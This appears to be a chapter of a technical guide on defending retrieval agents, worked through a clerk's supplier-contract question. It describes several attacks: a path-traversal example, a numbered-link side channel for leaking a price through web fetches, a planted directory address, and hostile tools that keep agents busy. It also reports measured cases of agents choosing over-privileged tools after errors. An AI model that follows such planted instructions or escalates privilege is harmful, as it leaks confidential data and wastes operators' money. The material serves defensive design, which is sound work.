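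The harness therefore has to check a tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that do this. Progent evaluates conditions on each call and requires approval before its policy can widen. ToolFence checks where sensitive argument values came from. ZTAC works out which object a call would reach before deciding whether to allow it, then confirms at the time of use that the call reaches the same object.

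ZTAC's extra step matters for files. If the policy allows everything in the `halden` folder, the path `halden/../payroll/2026.xlsx` starts with the allowed folder's name but leads to a payroll file. A shortcut in `halden` could also open Hallam's contract.

Argument checks also commonly refuse legitimate requests. A rule that allows only files under Halden's name would refuse the side letter that the company signed as Norwick Cartons. Allowing searches of the whole supplier folder would include the letter, but also Hallam's contract. A rule based on the supplier number helps only if someone has already linked the old name to that number.

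Limits on free text are even harder to enforce, because the harness can check that a web query is under ten words long but can't easily tell whether one of those words is a confidential price.

### Showing the model each tool's privilege

Even among the calls that the harness accepts, a model may choose a more powerful tool than the task needs. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labelling tools with their privilege would help, using the 544 scenarios of an existing benchmark, ToolPrivBench. In each scenario, the agent has three standard tools and three with wider powers, and any of the six can complete the task. For example, to change one employee's manager, the agent can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the employee database. The first call to each standard tool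 returns a temporary error, and a second call to the same tool succeeds.

The researchers added a note to each tool's description giving its privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In a separate condition, they told the agent to use the least privilege it could and to retry at the same level after a failure. Neither measure blocked any call.

In the table, an early escalation is a run in which the agent called a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones. A safe completion is a run in which the agent finished the task without using a powerful tool.

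| Model | Early escalation: no labels | Labels | Labels and instruction | Safe completion: no labels | Labels | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 14.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 41.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
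| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

Labels reduced early escalation in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost none to begin with. An equally long note about response times did not significantly reduce early escalation in any model, so the content of the label mattered.

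But the safe-completion results are much less encouraging. In four models, labels mostly delayed the escalation. When Qwen3.5-397B was asked to publish an article without labels, it tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three standard tools, got three errors and then switched to the same powerful tool. It retried the first tool, successfully, only when it was given the instruction as well as the labels.

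Llama-3.1-8B's low escalation rates are misleading, because labels also cut the share of tasks it completed from 82.0% to 45.2%. Of the 544 scenarios, it called a nonexistent tool after an error in 96 without labels and in 296 with them. A harness like the one in Czapla's demonstration would have run a real function if an invented name happened to match it.

Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can complement enforcement but not replace it. Their scenarios mostly involve changing records, so applying the result to retrieval is an inference, though a reasonable one where both a narrow and a broad search are available. Much of the escalation was a reaction to errors. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1% of scenarios. A harness that retries a failed search of Halden's files before reporting the error would remove one reason for the model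 to search the whole drive.

The operator should write the labels, because a tool's supplier could understate what the tool can do. The labels don't have to be perfect. On a sample of 100 scenarios, most of the effect remained in the two models tested when 30% of the label values were replaced with random ones.

### Whose rights the back end checks

If the drive checks only the assistant's account, the clerk can read the legal memo on the Halden contract by asking the assistant about it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. As Surapani and colleagues point out, the back end has to know whom the agent is acting for and what that person delegated to it.

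The back end is the file store, database or search service that holds the data. If the harness sends the clerk's identity with each request, the back end can remove records the clerk isn't allowed to see before the model receives anything. The identity has to come from the login session, because if the model filled it in as an argument, planted text could get the model to change it.

Zang and colleagues tested this arrangement with their extraction attack. They randomly assigned the records in each of three data sources to one of three levels: Normal (50%), Plus (30%) or Pro (20%). A Normal account could retrieve only Normal records, a Plus account could retrieve Normal and Plus records, and a Pro account could retrieve all three. The back end looked up the account's level and filtered the records before it ran each request. The attacker could again ask 200 questions at each level.

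The attack recovered no record above the account's level in any of the nine possible combinations of source, account and forbidden group. Within the permitted groups, it recovered an average of 68.6% of the records (range 51% to 86%), about as much as without the tiers.

A correct filter should produce these zeros, since the agent couldn't reveal records it never received. They confirm that the implementation worked against this attack, but they don't cover forbidden information that is repeated in a permitted record, for instance if an email that the clerk may read quotes the legal memo. The 68.6% is more informative about what access control doesn't prevent. A user with legitimate access can still copy most of a collection through the agent, and so can an attacker whose planted text makes the agent act with that user's rights.

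Many tools may have no such filter. Zang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to examine the public documentation of 4,626 tools that retrieve information, and found no mention of limits for particular users, documents or fields in 56.2% of cases. In a separate audit of 735 official plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents, Claude Code found no code that checks for such limits in 76.2%. The service behind a plugin may enforce its own limits, so a missing check doesn't prove that a system is insecure. But someone who connects a tool should look for the check, because even when a tool requires an API key, that key may give access to everything.

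Search indexes need the same filter as the documents. The clerk's `search_files` tool returns excerpts, so an index built with an administrator's account could reveal a sentence from the memo even though `read_file` would refuse to open the memo itself. Cached results create a similar gap because, as Zhou and Zhang note, they can outlast the user's right to see the source.

Back-end checks block legitimate work whenever the recorded rights are out of date. They can also cause wrong answers without an obvious refusal. Suppose the clerk has access to the 2023 agreement but, by mistake, not to the amendment. If the drive omits the amendment without a warning, the assistant will report a notice period of 60 days without any caveat. A message that the search withheld some results would warn the clerk, but it would also disclose that a restricted document exists. Most companies could accept that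 disclosure for supplier contracts, but the very existence of a disciplinary file may be confidential.

### Which fields come back

After the back end approves a record, the harness can still pass on only part of it. In *PrivacyPeek*'s hospital case, a tool that returned only test results would have kept the patient's identity number out of the context, so no later instruction could have extracted it.

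This limit works best with structured data. The contract register might have separate columns for the renewal date, notice period, price and bank account, so a renewal tool could return only the first two. The agreement itself is a PDF, and its notice clause may refer to a definition ten pages earlier. A program that extracts one clause will sometimes omit the sentence that changes its meaning. Removing account numbers and price schedules and returning the rest is safer, as long as the clerk's question isn't about them.

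Length limits are a poor substitute for field limits. Anthropic's web fetch tool has a setting that truncates long text, which controls cost but removes whatever comes last, relevant or not. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the tool's documentation, the setting doesn't apply to PDFs. Newer versions let Claude write code that filters a page before the text enters the context. This can save many tokens, but Claude chooses what to keep, so an operator can't use it to guarantee that a field stays out.

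### Limits on web retrieval

On the open web, the operator doesn't control the back end, and every request can carry information to a stranger. In an earlier English edition of *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic warns against using the tool where Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data. It suggests that operators worried about leaks disable the tool, cap the number of fetches or restrict the domains.

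The tool itself also limits Claude to fetching addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. If planted text tells the model to add Halden's prices to the end of an address, the tool rejects the resulting address because it hasn't appeared before. The clerk's fifth call would still work, because the address of the terms page appeared in the fourth call's search results. The tool also rejects some useful guesses, such as an address the model remembers from training or the next page of a numbered list.

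The tool accepts addresses from user messages, from the results of the developer's own tools and from earlier web searches and fetches. Willison (2025) pointed out that developers often paste untrusted text into user messages, so the tool treats an address that an attacker put in that text as one the user supplied. Hybrid retrieval can easily create this problem, because the program may put the preloaded documents in the same message as the clerk's question.

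The developer's own tools open another gap. A tool that runs code returns whatever the code prints, so Claude could make an address it had just composed eligible for retrieval by printing it. The newer documentation describes a setting, `url_sources`, that lets an operator exclude the results of some tools by listing either the tools to exclude or the tools to accept. Listing the tools to accept is safer, because any tool a developer adds later is excluded by default.

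The newer edition also describes a refusal of addresses that appear to contain a password or API key, unless the credential was in the system prompt or the text of a user message. That exception has the same weakness as the rule on addresses, because it would cover a credential in a configuration file that a program pastes into the user message.

Even a perfect version of the address rule would still let an attacker extract small amounts of data. Suppose an attacker's page contains 1,000 links, numbered 000 to 999, and an instruction to open the links that spell out Halden's price. Every address is already in the conversation, so the tool accepts them all. The attacker learns three digits from each fetch. In general, n choices among k links can convey kⁿ different messages, so two fetches are enough for any six-digit price.

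A cap on uses limits how much data can leak this way. If a turn allows five fetches and one loads the attacker's page, the other four can carry 12 digits, which is enough for a price or a telephone number but not for a contract. Anthropic's tool has no cap unless the developer sets one. Failed fetches count towards the cap, so a few broken links can use up the allowance before the assistant reaches the page it needs.

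An allowlist of domains closes the channel more directly, because the attacker's server is not on it. For the clerk, the list could contain Halden's own site. Anthropic warns that a domain written with a Cyrillic "а" can look identical to the real one, so operators should use plain ASCII names. An allowed domain includes its subdomains, which is risky if strangers can create pages on them. An allowed site may also forward data or host public comments.

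How much useful material an allowlist blocks depends on the task. It would block almost none of the sources needed to answer the renewal question, but most of the news reports that could explain why Halden's prices rose. Blocking only known bad domains would permit those reports, but an attacker can register a new domain in minutes.

Another compromise is to let the tool read only from a cache of pages that a crawler has already collected. No request then reaches the site, so its owner learns nothing. The model can still read text that an attacker planted before the crawl. Pages behind a login or published since the crawl are unavailable, and Halden's terms may have changed in the meantime. Anthropic's tool uses a cache by default, but it does so to save time rather than to prevent leaks, and it retrieves the page from the site when the cache has no copy.

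A harness could also limit live requests to addresses that an independent crawler had already found on the public web. This would block an address with Halden's prices attached, but it would allow the thousand numbered links if the attacker had published them early enough for the crawler to find.

### Designs that separate plans from untrusted text

The limits so far restrict what a redirected model can do. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tries to prevent retrieved text from choosing the actions at all. It divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is a program that runs code one step at a time. For the clerk's question, it would work like this:

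1. A privileged model receives the clerk's question and the tool descriptions, but no retrieved text. It writes a short program that searches for Halden's contract files, reads each one, extracts the dates and notice periods, and uses the latest document where they differ.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the calls. It stores each result in a variable, with a record of where the value came from and who may receive it.
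3. Where the program needs to understand a document, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and must return its answer in a fixed form, such as a date and a number of days.
4. Before each call, the interpreter compares the records attached to the arguments with the operator's policy. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

An instruction planted in the price-list email would reach only the quarantined model, which can't call tools. The privileged model never receives the email, so the instruction would not lead it to add a step that sends the contract elsewhere.

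The design guarantees that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan, but planted text can still corrupt a value. If the email falsely gives the notice period as 30 days, the quarantined model may return 30 and the clerk will miss the deadline. The protection also makes the agent less useful. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed somewhat fewer of the users' tasks than an unprotected agent.

FIDES, a 2025 design from Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop of calls and results but attaches labels to the data. An integrity label records whether a source is trusted. A confidentiality label records who may receive the data. When the context contains items x₁ to xₙ, it is trusted only if every item is trusted, and

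readers(context) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ).

The symbol ∩ means that text that could depend on several items may go only to someone entitled to all of them. The harness allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient meets this condition. It can also require a trusted context for calls with serious effects.

Strict labels would stop the clerk's original run at its fourth call. The agreement entered the context in the second call, and only company staff may read it. From then on, anything the model writes might reveal part of the agreement, so the harness can't let the model send a query to an outside search company. The labels track only what the model had read when it wrote the query, so they would block "Halden Packaging standard terms notice period" even though it seems harmless.

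FIDES can avoid some of these refusals by hiding a result in a variable, so that only the variable's name enters the model's context and the context keeps its earlier labels. FIDES can then ask a separate model a narrow question about the hidden text and restrict the form of the answer. For the agreement, the question might be whether the supplier's published terms apply, with yes or no as the only answers. The operator would have to allow this one-bit answer to influence a web search. According to Zhou and Zhang, the protection from labelling systems depends on accurate labels and on the rules for releasing data.

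### When the next query depends on the last result

A search agent's next query can depend on anything it has read. CaMeL and FIDES restrict that dependence because an attacker may have written some of the text.

A plan can make one step depend on the result of another if someone foresees the need. CaMeL's program could have the quarantined model look for any former name of the supplier, then search the drive for that name. If a document gave the former name as Norwick Cartons, the search would find the side letter. The document's text would affect the words of the query, but not whether the program made the query, which tool it used or who received the query.

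The question about Halden's prices is harder. An invoice might mention an energy surcharge, which suggests a search for electricity prices, which leads to a report about a fire at a paper mill. The plan couldn't have included a search prompted by that report, because the assistant had no reason to make it until it read the report. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem for permissions, where an initial grant has to allow useful discovery while limiting what can follow from it.

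An operator can relax the restriction by letting the interpreter return to the privileged model for a new plan, but the model then needs some information about what the last plan found, and untrusted text may have shaped that information. The operator can also have the harness ask the clerk to approve each unexpected query, but a clerk who has approved twenty harmless ones will probably not read the next one carefully.

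A third option is to let untrusted text influence what the assistant does, but only in a run where it can do little damage. The assistant could research cardboard prices in a separate context that contains public pages and no company documents, with tools that only search and read. A planted page could still mislead the assistant or waste its time, but the assistant would have no contract to leak. The clerk or a second run would then receive the result as untrusted text. This works well for the price question unless the assistant needs a confidential invoice to know what to search for.

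These designs therefore suit the renewal question much better than open-ended research. For research, the operator has to accept less protection, use less private data or allow fewer searches.

### A policy for the contract question

The policy below applies to the hybrid arrangement, where the agreement and its amendment are already loaded. The contract register also holds the supplier's number, former names and web domain, and only the purchasing department can edit it.

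| Enforcement point | Rule | Legitimate call it may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The model receives `search_files`, `read_file`, `search_web` and `fetch_page` | Emailing Halden to confirm the date |
| Accepted calls | The harness runs only these four tools. It adds Halden's supplier number to every file request, and the model can't change it | Reading a relevant file that someone stored under the wrong supplier |
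| Credentials | The drive checks the clerk's rights, for excerpts as well as whole files | Reading an amendment that the clerk should be able to open but can't |
| Returned fields | The harness removes bank details and price schedules | Checking whether a price change affects renewal |
| Onward flow | A web query contains only Halden's registered name and a phrase from a fixed list. The assistant may fetch only addresses on Halden's registered domain that appeared in this run's web results, up to three times. Contract text may go only to the clerk | Reading Halden's terms on a new domain |

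Under another rule, if Halden's site refuses access to a page, the harness blocks any other request for that page during the run and reports the refusal to the clerk. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal had no effective rule of this kind.

The policy lets the agreement influence the web search slightly. After reading the clause about published terms, the model may choose the phrase "standard terms" from the list. The search company learns that someone is interested in Halden's terms, but it can't receive a price or a sentence from the contract. If the list has eight phrases, each search conveys at most three bits (2³ = 8), so three searches could convey up to nine.

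Suppose the web search returns the terms page on Halden's own site and the trade-directory entry that an attacker has edited to give a new address for Halden's terms. The model requests the genuine page first, then requests the address from the directory to compare the two.

| Check | Terms page on Halden's site | Address from the trade directory |
|---|---|---|
| Is `fetch_page` on this run's list? | Yes | Yes |
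| Did the address appear in this run's web results? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it on Halden's registered domain? | Yes | No, so the harness refuses the call |
| Are any fetches left? | Yes, three | Not reached |
| Does the request contain only the address? | Yes | Not reached |
| Result | The page enters the context as untrusted text | No request leaves the company |

The second call passes the first two checks, and a harness that relied only on Anthropic's address rule would have made the call. This harness returns a short error message that the domain is not registered for this supplier. It leaves the directory entry's text out of the message so that it doesn't repeat any instruction in the entry.

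The refusal would be a mistake if Halden really had moved its website. The assistant can tell the clerk that a directory lists a different address, and the clerk can ask the purchasing department to confirm the address with Halden by telephone. If Halden confirms it, someone updates the register and the next run can read the page. The clerk doesn't have to wait for an answer, because the amendment already gives the 90-day notice period.

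## Stopping tool loops

The policy for the contract question limits what the assistant can reach, but apart from the three web fetches, it doesn't limit how many tool calls the assistant makes. An assistant could follow every rule and still search Halden's files repeatedly for the same missing letter. That would be a tool loop, a run of tool calls that continues without bringing the task closer to completion. The number of calls alone doesn't identify a loop, because a research question may need dozens of searches and a simple lookup can be stuck after three.

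### Four loops and the searches they resemble

| Loop | What the trajectory contains | A productive run that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a failed search | `search_files` for "Halden side letter" returns nothing, and the same call follows | A second attempt after a timeout, which returns files |
| Rewording a question the source can't answer | "Halden side agreement", "Halden variation" and "Halden addendum" all return the same three files | Queries that use a name or date from an earlier result and return unread files |
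| Polling for a change | `fetch_page` loads Halden's terms page every few seconds in case the 2027 terms have appeared | A few checks at sensible intervals, with a deadline |
| Being kept busy by a hostile tool or page | Every result contains a request for one more step, and none helps with the answer | A long document in several parts, each of which fills a gap in the answer |

Repeated searches are the easiest loops to detect. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) count a step as looping only if the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks take many tool calls. With its full history in the context, the model looped in 29.0% of runs. When the harness summarised older steps to keep the history to about 4,000 tokens, the rate rose to 57.3%.

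The summaries cause loops partly because they can omit the record of a call. In 300 reconstructed histories, the model repeated its latest call 3.3% of the time when the record was present and 48.8% of the time when the researchers removed it. But in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that was still in its context word for word.

Larger models loop too. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ran with a compressed history, 48% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 12% of runs without one. Difficult tasks probably cause both loops and failures, so the gap doesn't show how many failures the loops caused.

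Loops in which the agent rewords its searches are harder to detect than exact repeats because no two calls are identical. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) tested seven research agents and asked each one, at every step, what it would answer if it had to stop there. Most came close to their final accuracy after several searches, then kept searching and found fewer and fewer new documents. In one example, the answer was available at step 8, but the agent didn't stop until step 23. Two of the seven kept improving gradually, so late searches aren't always wasted.

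A test for exact repeats can miss polling, because a status report may change slightly each time, for instance from 14 pending updates to 12. Polling also doesn't need a model. An ordinary program can check Halden's page once a day and start the assistant only when the text changes, using no tokens until then.

### What a long run costs

Suppose the base prompt has b tokens, each tool result has r tokens, and every result stays in the context. In turn t, the model reads the base prompt and the t − 1 results so far, which is b + (t − 1)r tokens. Over T turns, the total input is

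Tb + r(0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)) = Tb + rT(T − 1)/2.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum to study attacks on an operator's bill. The table uses b = 3,000 and r = 2,000, and excludes the text the model writes.

| Turns | Base prompt | Tool results | Total input tokens | Input in the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 35,000 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 120,000 | 21,000 |
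| 20 | 60,000 | 380,000 | 440,000 | 41,000 |
| 40 | 120,000 | 1,560,000 | 1,680,000 | 81,000 |

A loop that runs for eight times as many turns uses 48 times as many tokens. The calls near the end of a loop therefore use the most tokens, and they are the least likely to help.

Prompt caching lowers the price of rereading. The provider keeps its computation for the start of a prompt and charges less for those tokens on the next request if the text up to that point hasn't changed. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price and storing them is free. In 40 turns, the model reads 81,000 tokens for the first time and rereads 1,599,000, which costs as much as 240,900 tokens at full price. Five turns cost as much as 13,400. The 40-turn run is therefore still about 18 times as expensive as the five-turn run, and caching doesn't free any space in the context window.

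Clearing old results slows the growth. If the harness keeps only the latest three results, the model reads at most 9,000 tokens per turn. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, a 2026 analysis of pricing, describes the same pattern in conversations, where the cost of a session grows in proportion to its length once the oldest text starts to drop out.

The two savings interfere with each other, though. Removing an old result changes the prompt, so the provider can't reuse its computation for anything after that point.

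| Arrangement over 40 turns | Tokens read | Full-price equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, no caching | 1,680,000 | 1,680,000 |
| Keep everything, with caching | 1,680,000 | 240,900 |
| Keep three results, no caching | 348,000 | 348,000 |
| Keep three results, with caching | 348,000 | 237,300 |

At these prices, clearing a result every turn saves almost no more than caching alone. Clearing several results at once, less often, would keep more of the caching discount.

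An agent may also need old tool results that the harness clears. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks keeping old results, deleting them, and having a program replace each with a short summary of its facts. Keeping the results cost 21.2–35.9% more than the alternatives. But when a task depended on earlier results, agents whose old results were deleted completed only 2 of 12 tasks with each of two providers. With summaries, they completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other.

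Repeated work can also cancel the tokens saved by summarising history. In the CodeGym tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B used about 24,300 tokens per task with its full history and 23,900 with summaries, because it took more steps with summaries. When the harness cut off old steps instead, the model used 34,800 tokens and completed fewer tasks. Summaries that included a list of past calls still led to loops in 52.0–62.7% of runs.

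### Attacks that leave the task completed

Some attackers want to waste computation by keeping the agent working, unlike those who plant instructions to steal data or trigger an action. They have a reason to let the agent finish the user's task, since a correct answer makes the attack harder to notice.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested a malicious server behind a tool that the agent had a legitimate reason to call. The server disguised a single lookup as a long procedure and returned the genuine result only at the end. Across six models and two benchmarks, this multiplied the models' output tokens by 66 to 658. At the largest ratio, output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. In 76–96% of queries, the attack prolonged the run and the agent still completed the task. Other work on the same machines slowed to about half its normal speed.

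The researchers then asked the models to monitor their own behaviour for anything suspicious, and gave the full trajectories to two safety classifiers. All three methods flagged less than 3% of the attacks. The classifiers look for harmful content, and these trajectories were only tedious. The tests used a simulated agent and simple requests that needed one tool, so the size of the increase may differ in a working product.

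In *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), even the tool's replies are true. The attacker, a customer of an online service, supplies a status tool and adds an ordinary-sounding request to confirm that a background job has finished. In one example, the agent had to create a chat channel, post a message and confirm that the staff directory was up to date. It made 5 calls when the directory wasn't being updated. When the researchers simulated constant updates, the job never finished and the agent made 42 calls.

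That ratio depends heavily on the harness, because the agent stopped only when it reached a limit of 40 turns. With a limit of 200, another version of the attack on the same task used 200 calls. If caching works well, the attack also raises the bill by less than the call count suggests. In matched tests, it multiplied total tokens by a median of 8.70, but only by 1.62 on an estimate that counts the longest prompt once and adds the model's output.

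The request to wait is as important as the tool, since the agent never called the status tool when given the original request alone. Yu and colleagues also tried a version of the tool that checked only whether the updates pending at the first check had finished. The agent then stopped normally after 22 calls, compared with 40 in the matching attack. A legitimate polling tool should have a fixed target like this, because "everything is up to date" may never be true in a busy system.

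All the *OverServe* runs passed the checks on the original task, so an operator who monitored only the success rate would have found nothing wrong. The operator would miss accidental loops in the same way. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually ended a loop over the one that continued it. Its average run fell by more than two-thirds, from 15.00 steps to 4.67, while its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%.

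Operators therefore need to record calls, tokens and time for each kind of task and compare them with normal runs. If renewal questions usually take 4 calls, a run with 40 is worth checking even if the clerk was happy with the answer. Counting calls per tool also helps identify a server that has started to prolong its work.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What it stops | What it misses | Useful work it may stop |
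|---|---|---|---|
| Call cap | Any loop, eventually | Waste below the cap | Questions that need many searches |
| Token or money budget | Loops with large results | Short loops with small results | Tasks with long documents |
| Repeated-call check | Identical calls and short cycles | Reworded queries and changing status reports | A retry after a temporary error |
| New-information test | Searches that return the same files | A page that always supplies new but useless text | A search that finds nothing for several rounds before it succeeds |

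The harness has to apply at least one of these rules in code. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness*, a 2026 system for research tasks, lists sensible stopping conditions in its prompt, including a completed plan and a low expected benefit from further searches. But the model itself checks whether these conditions are met, and a model in a loop may get this wrong.

Caps are the simplest backstop. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, has one, and its documentation warns that disabling it may cause infinite loops, according to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026). But a cap on calls doesn't determine the cost. With the 3,000-token base prompt, 40 turns use 276,000 input tokens if each tool result has 200 tokens and 1,680,000 if each has 2,000. A spending limit accounts for this difference and for the price of the model's output.

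A fixed budget can also interrupt legitimate tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 legitimate workflows with a limit of $0.10 each. It completed 13, and the limit cut off 9. They then let the harness raise the limit to $0.13 or $0.16 when a program verified that the agent had reached a milestone. The agent completed 22, and the average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113. The model's claims of progress could not raise the limit, which matters because a hostile tool can cause a model to report progress falsely. The comparison covers only one model, and many research questions have no milestones that a program can check.

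The milestones for the clerk's question are easy to define: the harness must obtain the agreement, the amendment and a notice clause from each. A separate budget for each tool would also stop web searches from using up the money needed to read the contract.

Repeated-call checks vary in strictness. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts runs of three or more consecutive turns with the same tool and arguments, a pattern it found in 12.4% of one model's samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests computing a short code, or hash, for each call and looking for a match among recent calls, which also catches an agent that alternates between two calls. *CANDID* (2026), which controls agents that operate a computer's screen, looks for cycles of two to four actions and asks the model to confirm the loop before intervening.

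Blocking a repeated call saves the work of running it, but may not end the loop. When Chen and colleagues refused duplicate calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still proposed repeated calls in 71.3% of tasks, about the same as without the blocker. Each proposal used another inference call. Telling the model to finish may work better. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system for processing genetic data, an instruction to summarise ended 12 of 14 loops, and a cap on the number of calls ended the other two.

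A test for new information can catch reworded searches. Soudani and colleagues define the novelty of a search as

novelty = number of documents not returned before / number of documents returned.

If a query returns five files and the model has already received four of them, the novelty is 0.2. The controller also measures how much each query differs from the last one and how close it is to the user's question. A fourth measure, coverage, is the average score for the parts of the question, where each part scores 1 if the agent has answered it, 0.5 if it has partly answered it and 0 otherwise. If the clerk's assistant has found the renewal date and the current notice period but has only partly established whether the period has changed, coverage is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.83.

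Based on these measures, the controller lets the agent continue, redirects it or makes it answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, it reduced searches by 14 and raised accuracy by 3% on average. Novelty alone would be a poor rule, because an irrelevant document can be new and a hostile page can produce new text indefinitely. Similar wording isn't proof of a loop either, because the clerk needs both the "Halden agreement 2023" and "Halden agreement 2025" documents, whose names differ by one digit.

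### Two or three searches, or dozens

*AGENTPERF03-BP05 Implement agentic retrieval patterns for dynamic, agent-driven knowledge access*, part of AWS's guidance on building agents, recommends a cap of two or three retrieval iterations for most tasks. After each iteration, a small model judges whether the agent has enough information. If the agent reaches the cap without enough, it answers from the best material it has and indicates how uncertain the answer is.

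This would suit the clerk's question but not most research. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, and the agents' median number of searches per question ranged from 14 to 33. One of AWS's iterations can contain several simultaneous searches, but that doesn't account for the whole difference. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) includes tasks such as listing every company that meets several conditions, for which an agent may need hundreds of sources and has no clear sign that the list is complete.

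Much of the extra searching is wasted. GLM 5.1, the most accurate of the six agents, scored 74.1% with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, scored 38.0% with a median of 33. When agents answered correctly, they had generally found their evidence early and stopped soon afterwards. They continued for much longer in unsuccessful runs.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have preserved 86–92% of each agent's correct answers, and a limit of 40 would have preserved 97–99.8%. These are upper bounds, because the estimate assumes that an agent would have given the same answer if the harness had stopped it early. Raising the limit from 20 to 40 would roughly quadruple the input tokens of a run that used all its searches, but would add only a few correct answers per hundred questions.

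A cap on tool calls affects the answers as well as the cost. A cap of two calls would have stopped the clerk's original run before it reached the amendment. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested the effect of caps on 258 questions about linked records. With 10 calls allowed, the agent ran out of calls on 118 questions and answered 63.6% correctly. With 30 allowed, it ran out on 11 questions, and allowing more brought no measurable gain.

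The agent averaged only about 13 turns once the limit was high enough, but a cap at that average would have cut off many of the harder questions. Basing the cap on the longest successful runs is safer. Caps can also change which system looks best. In *DeepStress* (2026), rankings by correctness became reasonably stable only after about 50 calls.

A low cap may also worsen the opposite problem of agents stopping too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs, and another in which models used the number of turns as a reason to stop instead of checking for the decisive fact.

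### Answering when the search stops

When a limit ends the search, the harness still has to give the user something. OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its turn limit, and the user loses everything the agent found unless the developer handles that error. Running out of context has a similar effect. In the study by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch gave no final answer to 38.0% of questions, mostly because its context overflowed. In many of those runs, it had already retrieved a document with enough information to answer.

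The harness should therefore stop the search while there's still room for a reply. It can then make one last request without any tools, so the model can only write an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that this answer explain what the agent accomplished, why it couldn't finish and what the user could do next. It also recommends that the harness save the state so someone can resume the task.

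The answer also needs to distinguish facts the agent searched for and didn't find from facts it never searched for. The harness can supply the list of searches and the reason for stopping from its own records, since the model might report them incorrectly. If the model has to answer and hasn't been told it can leave gaps, it may fill them with guesses.

A two-call run could end with this message to the clerk: "The 2023 agreement requires 60 days' notice. The search reached its limit before I opened a 2025 amendment, which may change that period. Please check the amendment before relying on the 60 days." The clerk would still have to open the file, but would know which one and why.

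## Why a second run retrieves different things

The same assistant, asked the same question a few minutes apart, could produce both the two-call run that missed the amendment and the five-call run that found it. A builder who tested it once would see only the failure or only the success. In a live rerun, the harness repeats a task and calls the tools again, so anything that has changed since the first run can affect the second, and much of what changes is outside the builder's control.

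### Eight sources of variation

| Source | How it could change the clerk's run | Can the builder fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model happens to search for "Halden agreement" instead of "Halden contract" | Mostly, with a temperature of zero, or with a fixed random seed where the provider offers one |
| Numerical differences in serving | A rounding difference tips the balance between two equally good search terms | Only on the builder's own servers |
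| Silent model updates | The provider alters the model behind an unchanged name | Partly, by requesting a dated version until the provider retires it |
| Changed tools or tool descriptions | A supplier rewords the description of a tool, and the model calls it less often | Yes for the company's own tools; for others, only if the supplier offers fixed versions |
| Changed search rankings | The trade directory moves above Halden's own site | Yes for the company's own index, but not for a web search service |
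| Changed pages | Halden publishes its terms for 2027 | No, although the harness can keep a copy of the old page |
| Timing and rate limits | The drive times out, and the model answers from the search excerpts | Partly, by retrying failed calls and limiting how many runs happen at once |
| Memory left by earlier runs | A saved note gives the notice period as 60 days, so the model doesn't search | Yes, by starting every run from the same saved state |

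Some of these fixes suit a test better than a working product. Freezing the company's index would give every run the same search results, but the clerk would miss an amendment a colleague filed after the freeze.

### Why a temperature of zero is not enough

A model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ. The server turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

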